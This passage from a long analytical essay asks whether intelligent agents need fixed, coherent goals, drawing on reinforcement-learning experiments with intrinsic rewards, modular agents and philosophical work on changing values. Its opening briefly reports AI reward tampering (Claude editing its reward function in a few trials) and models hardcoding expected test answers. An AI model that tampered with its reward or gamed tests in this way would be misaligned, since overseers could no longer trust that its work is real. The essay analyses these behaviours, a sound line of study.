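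In a later essay about the models of 2025, TurnTrout concedes part of the critics' case. Language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, in stages, into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

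That result is weak evidence about motives, because a model that wanted reward might also pursue it by doing its tasks well instead of tampering. Turner acknowledges that nobody can yet test reliably for this. Models often cheat, for example by writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes cheating on a task as stated from exploiting a flawed reward during training, though the two often coincide. A model can do either without caring about the reward itself.

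R1-Zero's reward followed a fixed rule, but that doesn't show what goal, if any, R1-Zero learned. It may have learned to aim for correct answers, or for answers that satisfy the checking program. Or it may have learned only a collection of habits, such as rechecking the arithmetic and trying a second method, with no consistent ranking of outcomes behind them. All three would have earned much the same reward in training, so a single number can select for intelligent behaviour without producing an agent that has a single goal. To find out what a trained model prefers, researchers have to give it choices in which these possibilities lead to different behaviour.

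## Do agents with limited computing power need several motives?

The boundedness claim is that agents with limited computing power do better with several partly conflicting motives than with one consistent goal. Curiosity and play are the usual examples of helpful extra motives, so the first question is how much an agent would explore without them.

Suppose a machine has two buttons. The safe button pays 0.5 at every press. The other button has a 0.4 chance of being one that always pays 1, and otherwise it always pays 0. An agent that wants only the highest expected payout and has a single press should choose the safe button, which is worth 0.5 against 0.4. If it has ten presses, it should try the unknown button first, stay with it if it pays, and switch to the safe one if it doesn't. That plan is worth

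0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 9 × 0.5) = 6.7

while ten presses of the safe button are worth 5. Even with two presses, the unknown button is the better one to try first, by 1.1 to 1. The agent knows that its first press will probably earn nothing, but it explores anyway, like the agent that looked through a window before choosing a door.

### When the calculation is too hard

That calculation was easy because one press settled everything. Suppose the agent instead has a hundred plays on ten slot machines, each with an unknown chance of paying out. It could build up about 3 × 10²² different records of wins and losses along the way, and the best next play can depend on the record. Mathematicians have found a shortcut for some problems of this type, which scores each machine separately, but it fails when you can learn about one machine by playing another. Most real exploration is like that. An agent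 that can't do the full calculation needs something that takes less computation, such as a simple liking for things it hasn't tried.

Agents that learn by trial and error also struggle when rewards are far away. If a reward comes only after twenty correct moves in a row, with four possible moves each time, an agent moving at random will get it about once in a trillion attempts. Until then, it gets no reward whether it goes wrong at the first move or the last, so it can't tell which attempts came closer.

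Survival is an extreme case, as Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues (2012) point out in *Cognitive Bias for Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The most direct measure of survival has only two values, "alive" and "dead". An agent guided by this measure alone gets the same value throughout its life, and it can't learn from experience to predict death because it has never died. Evolution can use the measure because it works on many agents, some of which die.

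A single agent needs warnings before it dies. Potapov and colleagues describe pain as a sign that we are getting closer to death and pleasure as a sign that we are moving away from it. They think other emotions also help an agent learn faster how to survive. An agent without built-in curiosity might eventually discover that knowledge helps it stay alive, but it would have to survive long enough to do so. These rules of thumb also cause mistakes. Sometimes a person has to endure pain or refuse a pleasure to live, and Potapov and colleagues think people can do this only because they also have an abstract fear of death.

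### A bird that likes variety

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues developed a way to measure how much such extra motives help. They separated the score the designer cares about from the reward the agent tries to maximise, then searched for the reward that led to the highest score.

1. Choose the score, such as the number of worms a simulated bird eats in its lifetime.
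2. List many possible internal rewards, including the score itself.
3. Let the same kind of agent learn with each reward, in many randomly chosen environments.
4. Keep the reward whose agents get the highest average score.

A thorough search can't end with a reward that does worse than the score, because the score is one of the candidates. The experiments can show how much better another reward does.

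Their bird lived in a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm was always at the end of one corridor, but the bird could see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but its plans took no account of which corridors it had just checked. Its internal reward was

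reward = *w*₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + *w*₂ × (1 − 1/*c*)

where *c* is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. A positive *w*₂ therefore makes it like variety.

Birds that wanted only worms ate an average of 1.1 in 10,000 steps. They expected to find food where they had found it before, and got stuck. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5. Birds with the best weights found in the search, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for variety, ate 408.7, more than 370 times as many as the birds that wanted only worms. They got about 0.89 for doing something they hadn't done for ten steps, about six times what they got for a meal.

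Another of their experiments produced something like play. Two boxes stood in the corners of a grid. To eat, the agent had to open a closed box and take the food at the next step, before it escaped. The boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life, and for the next 10,000 every closed box contained food. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 internal rewards. The best one penalised the agent less for being hungry beside a box that was just opening (−0.01) than for being hungry at other times (−0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. By the time the food arrived, it had learned where both boxes were and how to open them. Some other rewards led agents to keep the boxes open more of the time, but those agents didn't stop to eat.

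Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the benefit comes from the agent's limits. They let the bird see the worm from anywhere and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random, whatever its reward. The bird never needed to plan more than eight steps ahead, and if it could plan that far, it did as well as possible by wanting only worms. Between these extremes, a liking for variety helped a great deal, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning.

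Improving the bird's memory also worked better than making it like variety. In a longer test with the worm hidden again, a bird that kept track of the corridors it had already checked ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with about 75 for the bird that liked variety.

Different limits call for different motives. In another test, Sorg and colleagues put a dark room in the middle of the grid, where the bird couldn't tell which of two squares it was in. A bird that wanted only worms kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to come out sometimes on the other, and ate about 14 worms per 1,000 steps. The best internal reward included a strong dislike of places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong, which is more like caution than the curiosity needed by the bird that couldn't see the worm. With that reward, the bird in the dark-room grid went the long way round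 and ate about 90. The same reward also raised the bird's score from about 34 to 78 in a grid where a giant fan blew it away from the worm.

These experiments are good evidence for one part of the boundedness claim, that a limited agent can do better by wanting something other than what its designer wants. They don't support the other part, that its wants should be inconsistent. The bird adds up food and variety with fixed weights and tries to maximise the total, so its goal is coherent if whole histories count as outcomes. The bird isn't strongly coherent unless its memory counts as part of the state of the world, because its reward depends on what it has done recently.

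Singh and colleagues suggest that evolution gave animals curiosity in the same way. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to get there. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. This liking for exploration is probably built in, rather than learned because exploring has led to food in the past, as one theory held. Children explore very soon after birth, when they have had little chance to learn such a link. Exploring also keeps its appeal when no food follows, whereas a learned signal of food loses its appeal.

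### Rewarding novelty

Selecting for measured progress toward a goal can sometimes make the goal harder to reach. Experiments with simulated robots in two mazes demonstrated this by evolving small neural networks that steered a robot, using sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal. In one version, the networks that brought their robots closest to the goal were most likely to produce offspring. In another, called novelty search, the networks most likely to produce offspring were those whose robots ended up farthest, on average, from the nearest final positions of other robots, past and present. A third version selected networks at random.

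| How networks were selected | Medium maze: runs that solved it | Hard maze: runs that solved it |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Most novel | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| At random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and a robot had to move away from the goal to get round them. Selecting for closeness to the goal filled the population with robots that sat in the dead ends, whereas selecting for novelty gave no credit for returning to a dead end that other robots had already found. Even in the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many attempts as selecting for closeness, an average of 18,274 compared with 56,334.

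How well novelty search works depends heavily on the surroundings. When the researchers removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal in 2. Robots could now keep reaching new places by wandering outside the maze. The researchers had also chosen to judge novelty by a robot's final position alone, which already gave the search useful information about what matters in a maze.

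Novelty search is strong evidence against always aiming straight at the goal, but much weaker evidence that agents need conflicting motives. "End up somewhere new" is a single objective, just like "end up near the goal". The robots didn't need a motive to seek novelty, because the breeding process selected for it. And a utility maximiser with a good map could have walked away from the goal for a while in order to reach it.

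In video games, programmers built curiosity into the agent itself. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game from the 1980s, gives no points until the player has climbed down several ladders, jumped over a rolling skull and picked up a key. DeepMind's Deep Q-Network, which in 2015 played many Atari games as well as people do, scored zero on it. In 2018 OpenAI trained an agent with a reward for unfamiliar screens in addition to the game's points. One network learned to predict the output of a second, random network, and the agent was rewarded for the prediction errors, which were largest on screens it had rarely seen. The agent averaged about 8,000 points, compared with roughly 4,700 for a human player.

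Later programs relied less on curiosity alone. Go-Explore, first announced in 2018, kept a record of promising situations and returned to them before exploring further, and it averaged more than 43,000 points. Its success agrees with the result from the bird that remembered its corridors, because better memory did much of what curiosity had done before. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It learned a range of policies, from very exploratory to purely score-seeking, and chose between them as it went along.

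Researchers on open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring new skills, give curiosity a larger role. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) calls a process open-ended if, from time to time and without end, it produces things that an observer finds new. The paper reports an earlier argument that only intrinsic motives can keep a machine learning in this way. Curiosity is such a motive because it depends on how much the agent is learning, whereas hunger and similar drives depend on the state of the body. This is a good reason to give a learner curiosity, but learning as much as possible could also be a single, fixed goal.

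### One network or four?

A better test of the boundedness claim comes from *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), which compares an agent that combines its needs into one reward with an agent that keeps them separate. The agents had four needs, which you could think of as food, water, warmth and company. Each need had an ideal level of 5, but started at 0.5 and fell slightly at every step. The agents moved around a grid with each resource concentrated in a different area, so an agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful would run short of the others.

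The single-network agent received one reward for bringing all four levels closer to the ideal. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each with a reward that depended on only one need. Every network took all the nearby resources and all four levels as input. The two agents had the same number of adjustable parameters, about 1.09 million. Both used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward from each possible move. The modular agent added up its four networks' estimates and usually took the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network's estimates are 5 for left and 4 for right, and the water network's are 1 for left and 3 for right, then right has the higher total, 7 to 6.

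Dulberg and colleagues varied how long each agent spent making random moves at the start of its 30,000 steps. The single-network agent did better with a longer random period. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single-network agents with almost no random moves. Their explanation is that when one of the modular agent's four networks steers it somewhere the other three would not have, those three learn about that place too.

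Halfway through, at step 15,000, the researchers also fixed the fourth need at 20, a level neither agent had met before. The single-network agent became worse at meeting its other three needs and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent was almost unaffected. The comparison was reasonably fair to the single-network agent, because the researchers had tuned one of the main settings for it and then used the same value for the modular agent. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up by the same group, found similar benefits in a variety of environments, and the modular agent also performed well as the number of needs grew.

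One likely reason is that separate modules have less to learn. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that the difficulty of standard reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the number of features an agent has to consider. Ten features with ten possible values each can combine in ten billion ways. If five modules each need only two of those features, they have 500 combinations to learn in total. In the 2022 experiment, though, every module received all the information, so each had to learn what it could ignore.

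Some of the advantage may come from the structure of the network, not from having several motives. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, all the agents had the same task, which was to travel to a target and stop there, but they learned more efficiently when the part of the network that estimates future reward was modular. To separate the two explanations, researchers could also give a single-goal agent a modular network, and train its parts separately on the four needs before combining them into one consistent ranking.

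Separate modules can also interfere with each other. In standard Q-learning, each module values a move as if that module will also choose the next one. Suppose food is one step to the left and water is one step to the right, each is worth 10, and taking either ends the trip. Rewards one step later count for 0.9 as much. The food module values waiting at 9, based on going left next, and the water module also values it at 9, based on going right next. Waiting therefore gets a total of 18 while each direction gets 10, so the agent waits forever. An agent with one combined reward would value waiting at 9 and move immediately.

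The four-need agents still looked after themselves in a grid where resources never ran out. Dulberg and colleagues recognise that coordination is a problem, and suggest adding another learning agent that adjusts the weight of each need as circumstances change. A forum post, *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, describes a related trade-off in a simulated agent with several simple drives. Even a moderate preference for moving around made it swerve erratically, but the post suggests that an agent without this preference might never discover new goals.

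An extra need can even replace the task it was supposed to support. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) gave agents an additional reward for relieving a need, with a provable limit on how much they could earn from it. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved their needs but left the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned them more at every setting the researchers checked. A need that the agents could satisfy by themselves was worse than no extra need. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the need got them working on the task again. These agents failed because of the same limits that made curiosity useful to the bird. They didn't find the policy that would have earned them the most reward, so a badly chosen motive could distract them from it.

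### Approximate maximisers

Exact utility maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system. Grace (2022) concludes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that every goal-directed thing is at best a "pseudo-agent", something that pushes towards a goal but isn't a true maximiser. An ordinary thermostat is near one end of the range of pseudo-agents, and a thermostat that also opens and closes the windows comes next. A system that would fund research and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is near the other end.

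Grace also imagines a machine that tidies a house using only a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Together, the reflexes determine how each part of the machine moves in every situation in the house. Its designers could choose reflexes that nearly always leave the house tidy, although the machine never considers what a tidy house is or compares ways of getting one. Grace expects that it wouldn't find strange new ways to tidy and might fail in unfamiliar conditions. She sees nothing that would push it to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes led it to change itself.

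The tidying machine behaves usefully without a utility function as a working part, but it doesn't show that intelligent behaviour is possible without one, because intelligent behaviour includes finding another method when the usual one fails. If someone moves the laundry basket, a machine with a reflex for carrying socks to the corner will keep leaving them on the floor there. Its designers could add reflexes for searching, but they would need to foresee each kind of problem or give the machine a general way to tell whether its actions are working.

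Grace's broader point doesn't favour several motives over one, either. A chess program with ten seconds per move only approximates the best play, but its only goal is still to win. Limited computing power makes an agent miss good moves, and the experiments with the bird suggest that whether a second motive would help it miss fewer depends on the case. Strong coherence only requires maximising "at least approximately", so the limits of physical computers don't rule it out.

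They do leave room for a wide range of designs, and Grace doubts that buyers will always want the one closest to a maximiser. Employers often prefer someone who predictably follows the rules to someone who advances the company's interests in unexpected ways. If a maximiser with a slightly wrong goal causes expensive side effects, buyers have a reason to choose a system that pursues its goal less thoroughly.

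### Does the agent need to know the score?

All the experiments with extra motives used a single score to decide which agent had done best: worms eaten for the bird, points for the Atari programs, and average distance from the ideal levels for the agents with four needs. A defender of utility functions can therefore reply that the extra motives are just good ways to serve one consistent goal. If curiosity stopped leading to more worms, the search would stop selecting it.

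In the search for weights, worms were what ultimately counted and variety was only a means of finding them, but the bird's reward contains no such ranking. The worm count was part of the program that tested different weights, and the bird would behave in exactly the same way if someone deleted that program once the weights were set. The bird chooses by its mixture of food and variety, and the worm count explains only why it has that mixture.

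The same explanation applies to animals, even though evolution has no goals. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising only its expected number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also values intermediate things such as food and sex. Potapov and colleagues go further and describe natural intelligence as one large survival heuristic that doesn't maximise any value function it was given.

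An agent that doesn't track the designer's score can't tell when its motives are lowering that score. If new worms began to appear always in the same corridor, the bird would go on visiting the other two, because it likes variety for its own sake. A bird that also kept track of worms eaten could notice the waste and become less curious. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method of this kind, which uses an agent's own experience to improve its internal reward during its lifetime. Such a system needs access to the designer's score while the agent is running, so the score is part of the system even if the agent chooses each action using only the internal reward.

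This works well when the score arrives quickly and often, as it does with worms. It works much less well for survival, because the first failure kills the agent before it can learn from it, or for an animal's number of descendants, because most of them will be born too late for the animal to learn from them. In those cases an agent has to rely on motives that worked for others before it, and it may have no reliable way to tell when one has stopped working.

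## Can an agent with a fixed goal take up new aims?

The simulated bird that liked variety would keep visiting two empty corridors for the rest of its life. A person would lose interest in cupboards that were always empty, and people lose interest in whole careers too. Many sceptics think intelligence depends on being able to change what you want, which an agent with a permanent goal apparently can't do.

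### Chess without a final goal

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2022) questioned the need for a permanent goal in two forum posts, the second titled *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. A wrapper-mind is an agent with one unchanging goal wrapped around all its abilities. It uses the goal to choose which ability to apply, and nothing it learns can alter the goal. People who write about AI risk often assume that advanced AI will have this structure. The argument against this assumption has four steps.

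1. Suppose an AI that wants to make paperclips also plays excellent chess. A routine aimed at winning chess games explains its play, because "make as many paperclips as possible" contains no advice about where to move a bishop.
2. The same goes for broader abilities, such as planning, proving theorems and guessing what other people are thinking. Each of them can serve many different goals.
3. Humans have these broad abilities to a far greater degree than other apes. Yet people's goals often change, and they often welcome the change.
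4. So general intelligence doesn't require a permanent outermost goal, and anyone who expects AI systems to have one needs a separate reason, such as evidence that evolution or training tends to produce it.

The argument is about whether goals are permanent. It allows that an intelligent agent's preferences may have to be consistent at any given moment.

The first two steps are a version of the insufficiency claim, and they leave out how an agent that can play chess and prove theorems decides which to do at a given time. It could use a final goal or a shifting mixture of wants. The third step rests on a single species, but one example is enough to show that a permanent goal isn't necessary. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers a biological explanation for the example: evolution built the pursuit of fitness into us through an immense variety of mechanisms spread around the body,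 with no separate module for values. The paper also claims that truly intelligent AI must be similarly flexible. That doesn't follow from nostalgebraist's argument, which shows only that minds without a permanent goal can be intelligent.

Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, accepts most of the argument. He thinks Yudkowsky also expects an AI's goals to be unstable at first, but he rejects the suggestion that they would stay that way. Bensinger expects capable agents to settle on stable goals eventually, because an agent whose goals keep changing will keep undoing its own work, like a woman who becomes a werewolf at every full moon and wants different things each time. This prediction about what intelligent agents become assumes that an agent could be clever enough to redesign itself before it had a permanent goal, so he and nostalgebraist seem to agree on the narrower question of what intelligence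 requires.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope also accepts that humans lack a permanent goal, but he rejects nostalgebraist's concession that an agent with a settled goal would always avoid influences that might change it. In Pope's view, a learning system has a range of values whose weights depend on the situation, and its existing values can give it a reason to adopt a new one. For example, someone brought up not to steal and to be nice may have to choose between charities, and these rules don't help much. Classical utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible, is more helpful for this choice, but it also has implications about stealing. The person may therefore apply it only to charity, or adopt a version that fits better with the old rules.

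Pope isn't opposed to utility functions as such. Replying to the second post, he says that for humans, maximising expected utility would look like a negotiated balance between all our values, rather than one narrow goal overriding the rest.

### Boredom as information

Instrumentalism is the view that reasoning can tell you how to get what you want, but not what to want. The philosopher Elijah Millgram (2006), in *Serial Hyperspecializers, and How They Think*, argues that this is a good theory for a different kind of creature from us.

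Millgram starts with ecology. The spotted owl is closely adapted to one environment and dies out when the forest is cut down, while weeds spread through many environments without fitting any of them especially well. A species could be both adaptable and specialised if its members had general-purpose bodies and specialised behaviour. Millgram imagines a creature he calls Piltdown Man, who adopts one of an existing stock of ways of life when young and follows it until death. If the yaks die out, a yak herder starves, though the herder's children can become farmers. Humans are more adaptable because they can work out new ways of living as they go along, including occupations that didn't exist when they were born, such as designing computer chips. Millgram calls creatures that can do this serial hyperspecializers.

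Someone new to an occupation doesn't yet have the standards for judging success in it. Millgram thinks that feelings guide them instead. Pleasure and displeasure show whether things are getting better or worse, and they fade when the change stops. Frustration is a sign that you can't do the job. Interest draws your attention to what is worth exploring, and boredom is a sign that you should look elsewhere. A photographer might notice that portrait sessions are always awkward and miserable, while afternoons spent animating clay figures pass quickly. The photographer concludes that clay is the thing to work on, and so learns from experience what to want.

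On this account, feelings can override goals. If you get everything you wanted and still feel like a failure, you may have wanted the wrong things. Even your survival might turn out, in your own experience, not to matter much. Millgram therefore thinks it is a mistake to ask which fixed goal boredom serves.

One objection is that boredom seems unnecessary. *The Sense of an Ending* (2009), a blog post, quotes Millgram's description of interest and boredom as "a kind of intellectual phototropism", like a plant's growth towards light. The post asks why we need to be pushed towards new ends, when it would be more efficient for our interests to last forever. Millgram's ecology suggests that we need the push because occupations disappear. When slide rules went out of use, their makers either learned to do something else or led dead-end lives, and a lifelong interest in slide rules would not have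 helped them.

But they would have learned the same thing from falling sales. Boredom is useful to them only if it comes before sales fall or reflects something that sales figures don't show. It is also unreliable. *Boredom and the Divided Mind* points out that people often put off what they know would be best simply because it is boring. For example, a nurse who is bored with double-checking doses should still double-check them.

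Millgram also defends having values that can't be compared. He describes someone who divides her time between medical journalism, art installations and a house in a small town. Each activity has its own standards, and none can be used to judge whether an exhibition is worth more than a well-kept garden. He argues that she can still divide her time sensibly by noticing which activities are going well. But this means comparing how well the three are going, so she may still satisfy completeness, the axiom that requires a preference or indifference between any two options. If she always moved her hours towards whichever activity was going best, an observer could work out her trade-offs from her diary, whatever she said about them.

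Consistency is still useful on this view. Millgram (2018) suggests in *Are you Serious?* that when someone exploits a contradiction in your preferences, as the fruit-seller did with the customer's circular ones, you come under pressure to rethink your priorities, which often helps you in other ways.

Philosophers disagree about how well the description fits people. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light upon the Great Endarkenment*, support the basic idea that humans can move from one specialism to another, while *Resisting the great endarkenment* agrees that we specialise intensely but denies that we do it serially. Millgram himself says that people become less flexible with age. He also thinks the ability to switch specialisms was probably a lucky by-product of evolution, since early human societies had too few occupations to reward it. If he is right, people were intelligent for a very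 long time while making little use of this ability.

### Where goals come from

A more radical criticism concerns the definition of intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue that defining a goal already defines a problem, whereas general intelligence begins earlier, when the problem is still taking shape. They add that designers could not solve this by giving the agent a universal goal that included all others, because whatever it did for some of those goals would set back the rest.

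Weinbaum and Veitas describe how agents and goals might form together. For example, two people with different views have to act jointly, so they argue. Neither can predict how the argument will go. Each point they settle becomes common ground, and their remaining disagreements keep the argument going until they reach a joint aim that neither had at the start. The argument can also get worse, and they part. Weinbaum and Veitas think that minds, species and societies all develop in roughly this way, and that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else.

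They also think the process rarely finishes, so most agents have "fluid identities" that change slowly. Such an agent is like an orchestra of sixty that replaces its three longest-serving players every year. 95 per cent of the members stay each year, but after twenty years none of the original players are left. The orchestra's musical aims could drift just as far, even if the players approved of each new recruit.

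This is a plausible account of how goals arise, and it identifies a gap in models like AIXI, which begin with an agent that already has something to maximise. It is weaker as an argument that goals must keep changing, because a process can produce something that then stays the same, as when a long negotiation ends in a constitution. Weinbaum and Veitas also use "intelligence" so broadly that even rivers and galaxies have a limited amount of it. In the ordinary sense of the word, an agent can be intelligent by being good at many unfamiliar tasks, even if its goal doesn't include all of them. The person who wanted to end malaria would need this kind of intelligence.

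### Can a fixed goal call for new aims?

Defenders of fixed goals can try to build Millgram's signals into the utility function. The simplest way would be to make interest valuable in itself, so that the agent drops any hobby that becomes dull. Such an agent would often change its pursuits while keeping the same final goal.

An agent that values interest would also differ importantly from Millgram's creature, which uses boredom as a guide. Suppose both can take a pill that makes whatever they are doing fascinating forever. The agent should take it, but the creature should refuse, just as a sailor who wants to reach port shouldn't jam the compass so that it always points straight ahead. Similarly, Millgram thinks the early utilitarians were right that pleasure and pain matter enormously but wrong to treat them as goals.

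A better candidate for the fixed goal is something boredom gives evidence about, such as living well or being healthy. Millgram thinks any such goal is either too vague to give guidance or too specific to apply in every way of life. For example, the operation that restores a woman to health after a mastectomy may be different for a photographer, whose job involves heavy lifting, than for an office worker.

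But a goal can be precise and still set different standards in different circumstances. "Be able to do what your work requires" leads to one operation for the photographer and another for the office worker, and the fruit shopper's formula leads to different baskets at different prices. Millgram's dilemma shows that a single list of instructions won't suit every way of life, but a utility function, unlike such a list, can recommend different actions as circumstances change.

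He also argues from the example of money. When a country replaces gold coins with banknotes, its reason can't be that it will have more gold coins, or more banknotes, than before. It needs some other standard to judge the change, and if it chose that standard too, it needs another to judge that choice, and so on. Choices of standard therefore can't all rest on costs and benefits measured by a further standard. That seems right, but it doesn't rule out a fixed final goal, because the regress can end with a standard that the agent never chose and that evolution or its designers supplied.

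### Learning what the goal is

Some apparent changes of aim are discoveries about the world. In *wrapper-minds are the enemy*, nostalgebraist argues that values must be open to revision to be about anything at all, because caring about something means caring about a thing in your model of the world, and you can revise that model. This is a good point about models, but a fixed utility function can accommodate much of it.

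Suppose a gardening robot gets a utility of 1 if the garden is the way its owner wants it, and 0 otherwise. It starts out 70 per cent sure that she wants a lawn and 30 per cent sure that she wants a meadow, so it mows. Then she complains about the mower. The robot considers this complaint six times as likely if she wants a meadow as if she wants a lawn, so the odds of lawn to meadow go from 7:3 to 7:18. A meadow is now 72 per cent likely, and the robot puts the mower away. Its utility function hasn't changed, though a neighbour might say that the robot used to want a lawn and now wants a meadow.

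Darcey, a commenter on nostalgebraist's post, asks whether a paperclip maximiser could learn from people what paperclips are, instead of having a built-in definition. It might learn that paperclips are for holding paper together, and therefore that it needs to preserve both paper and people. If people started clipping thicker bundles, it would make bigger clips. Darcey doesn't recommend building it, because people could redirect it by using the word "paperclip" for something else. An agent that learns what its goal means still needs a rule for what counts as evidence, and a bad rule can lead it to pursue almost anything.

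The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that any agent with a complicated goal in the real world will have to learn its utility function, because nobody could write one down. If a paperclip maximiser's utility depended on how many paperclips it could see, it would keep looking at the ones it had, because turning away to make more would lower its utility. If its utility depended on the number of paperclips in its internal picture of the world, its designers would have to know beforehand how a machine far more advanced than any they had seen would represent a paperclip. Millidge therefore expects designers to train the function on examples. Further experience could then change it, for better or worse, which would make such agents more like people.

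He is probably right that such a function is hard to write by hand. But a function that the agent learned from a million examples and then kept is as fixed as one that a programmer typed in. If the agent goes on learning, it may be like the robot in the garden, which keeps improving its estimate of something that stays the same. Or there may be no fact about what it ought to want, and its experiences simply change its preferences. The agent lacks a permanent goal only in this last case.

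Millidge also expects an agent that plans too hard against a faulty learned function to act incoherently, because its plans exploit random errors in the function. A reader replied that the agent would more likely pursue some bizarre goal quite consistently. The reader has the better case under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since a plan that is best according to an error-filled function still maximises a single function. Millidge's argument is about which agents people can build, so it bears on the formation claim.

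### When the picture of the world changes

Sometimes an agent learns that the things its goal referred to don't exist. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms. It then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects and may not appear in its new model. Its old utility function isn't defined for states described in the new terms.

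AIXI avoids the problem because its reward arrives through an input channel, which stays the same even when its model of the world changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually want it to change something in the world, and an agent whose goal is to maximize a signal may tamper with the signal.

His own proposal is to translate the goal. For each state *s* in the new model, the agent works out how likely each state *o* of the old model is to be its counterpart, and then averages the old utilities:

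*u*(new state *s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) · *u*(*o*)

To find the translation φ, a program looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one back, that let each model predict the other as accurately as possible. If you translate a state from the new model into the old one, work out the effect of an action there, and translate the result back, you should get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also make matching predictions about what the agent will see.

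De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs matched the squares of the two corridors as follows.

| Square in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor |
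|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end therefore keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. The agent would then assign a utility to a square it had never imagined, and that utility would come as much from the translation rule as from its original goal.

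The old goal doesn't determine which rule to use, either. In the four-square corridor, "at the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same square, but in the longer corridor they describe different squares. De Blanc thinks the right end is the natural choice, though he concedes that the other is marginally plausible. An agent that wanted only to be on square four has no basis for choosing between them. He calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

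The programmers could choose a translation rule before switching the agent on, and de Blanc suggests doing this for a family of possible models. The original goal and the rule would together form one complete utility function. The rule would work only for models the programmers had allowed for. An agent that invented a completely new kind of physics would have to improvise a translation, and two agents with identical goals might improvise different ones.

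Strong coherence requires a fixed utility function over states of the world, but an agent can only evaluate states as it currently describes them. This is a serious difficulty for strong coherence. It gives less support to the idea that intelligence needs conflicting motives, because the agent in the corridor is trying to keep its goal, and an agent with a dozen drives would have to translate all of them.

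### Changes that no earlier goal supports

In another comment on nostalgebraist's post, Charlie Steiner says that anyone who wants changing goals can program the changes in, and that the result will still be equivalent to some fixed goal, just as the universe moves while following fixed equations. Donald Hobson, replying to the same post, imagines a machine that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on makes staples.

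Whether Steiner is right about this machine depends on its preferences beforehand. Suppose it can make ten paperclips or ten staples a day for ten days, and the walrus is due at the end of day five. The machine can trade one paperclip for a blindfold.

- If its utility function counts paperclips made before the walrus and staples made after it, the machine scores 100 without the blindfold and 99 with it, so it doesn't buy one. Its final goal was the same all along.
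- If it cares only about paperclips now, and will care only about staples later, it expects 50 paperclips without the blindfold and 99 with it, so it buys one. Its final goal would otherwise have changed.

The 1-or-0 function over histories fits the second machine too, but only restates its behaviour. So final ends can change without support from any earlier end. Some people's ends may change this way. Millgram mentions the French Decadents, who thought experience had taught them that health was undesirable. If there was a fact about how to live well and they were learning about it, they resembled the robot in the garden. If there was no such fact, they simply came to want something else.

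Intelligence does not seem to require changes of the second sort. If a change makes an agent better at something, there is a standard by which it is better, and a utility function could use that standard. An agent with that function would have a reason to make the change as soon as it recognised the benefit. If a change makes the agent no better by any standard, it does not make the agent more intelligent, just as switching to staples did not make the machine that saw the walrus more intelligent.

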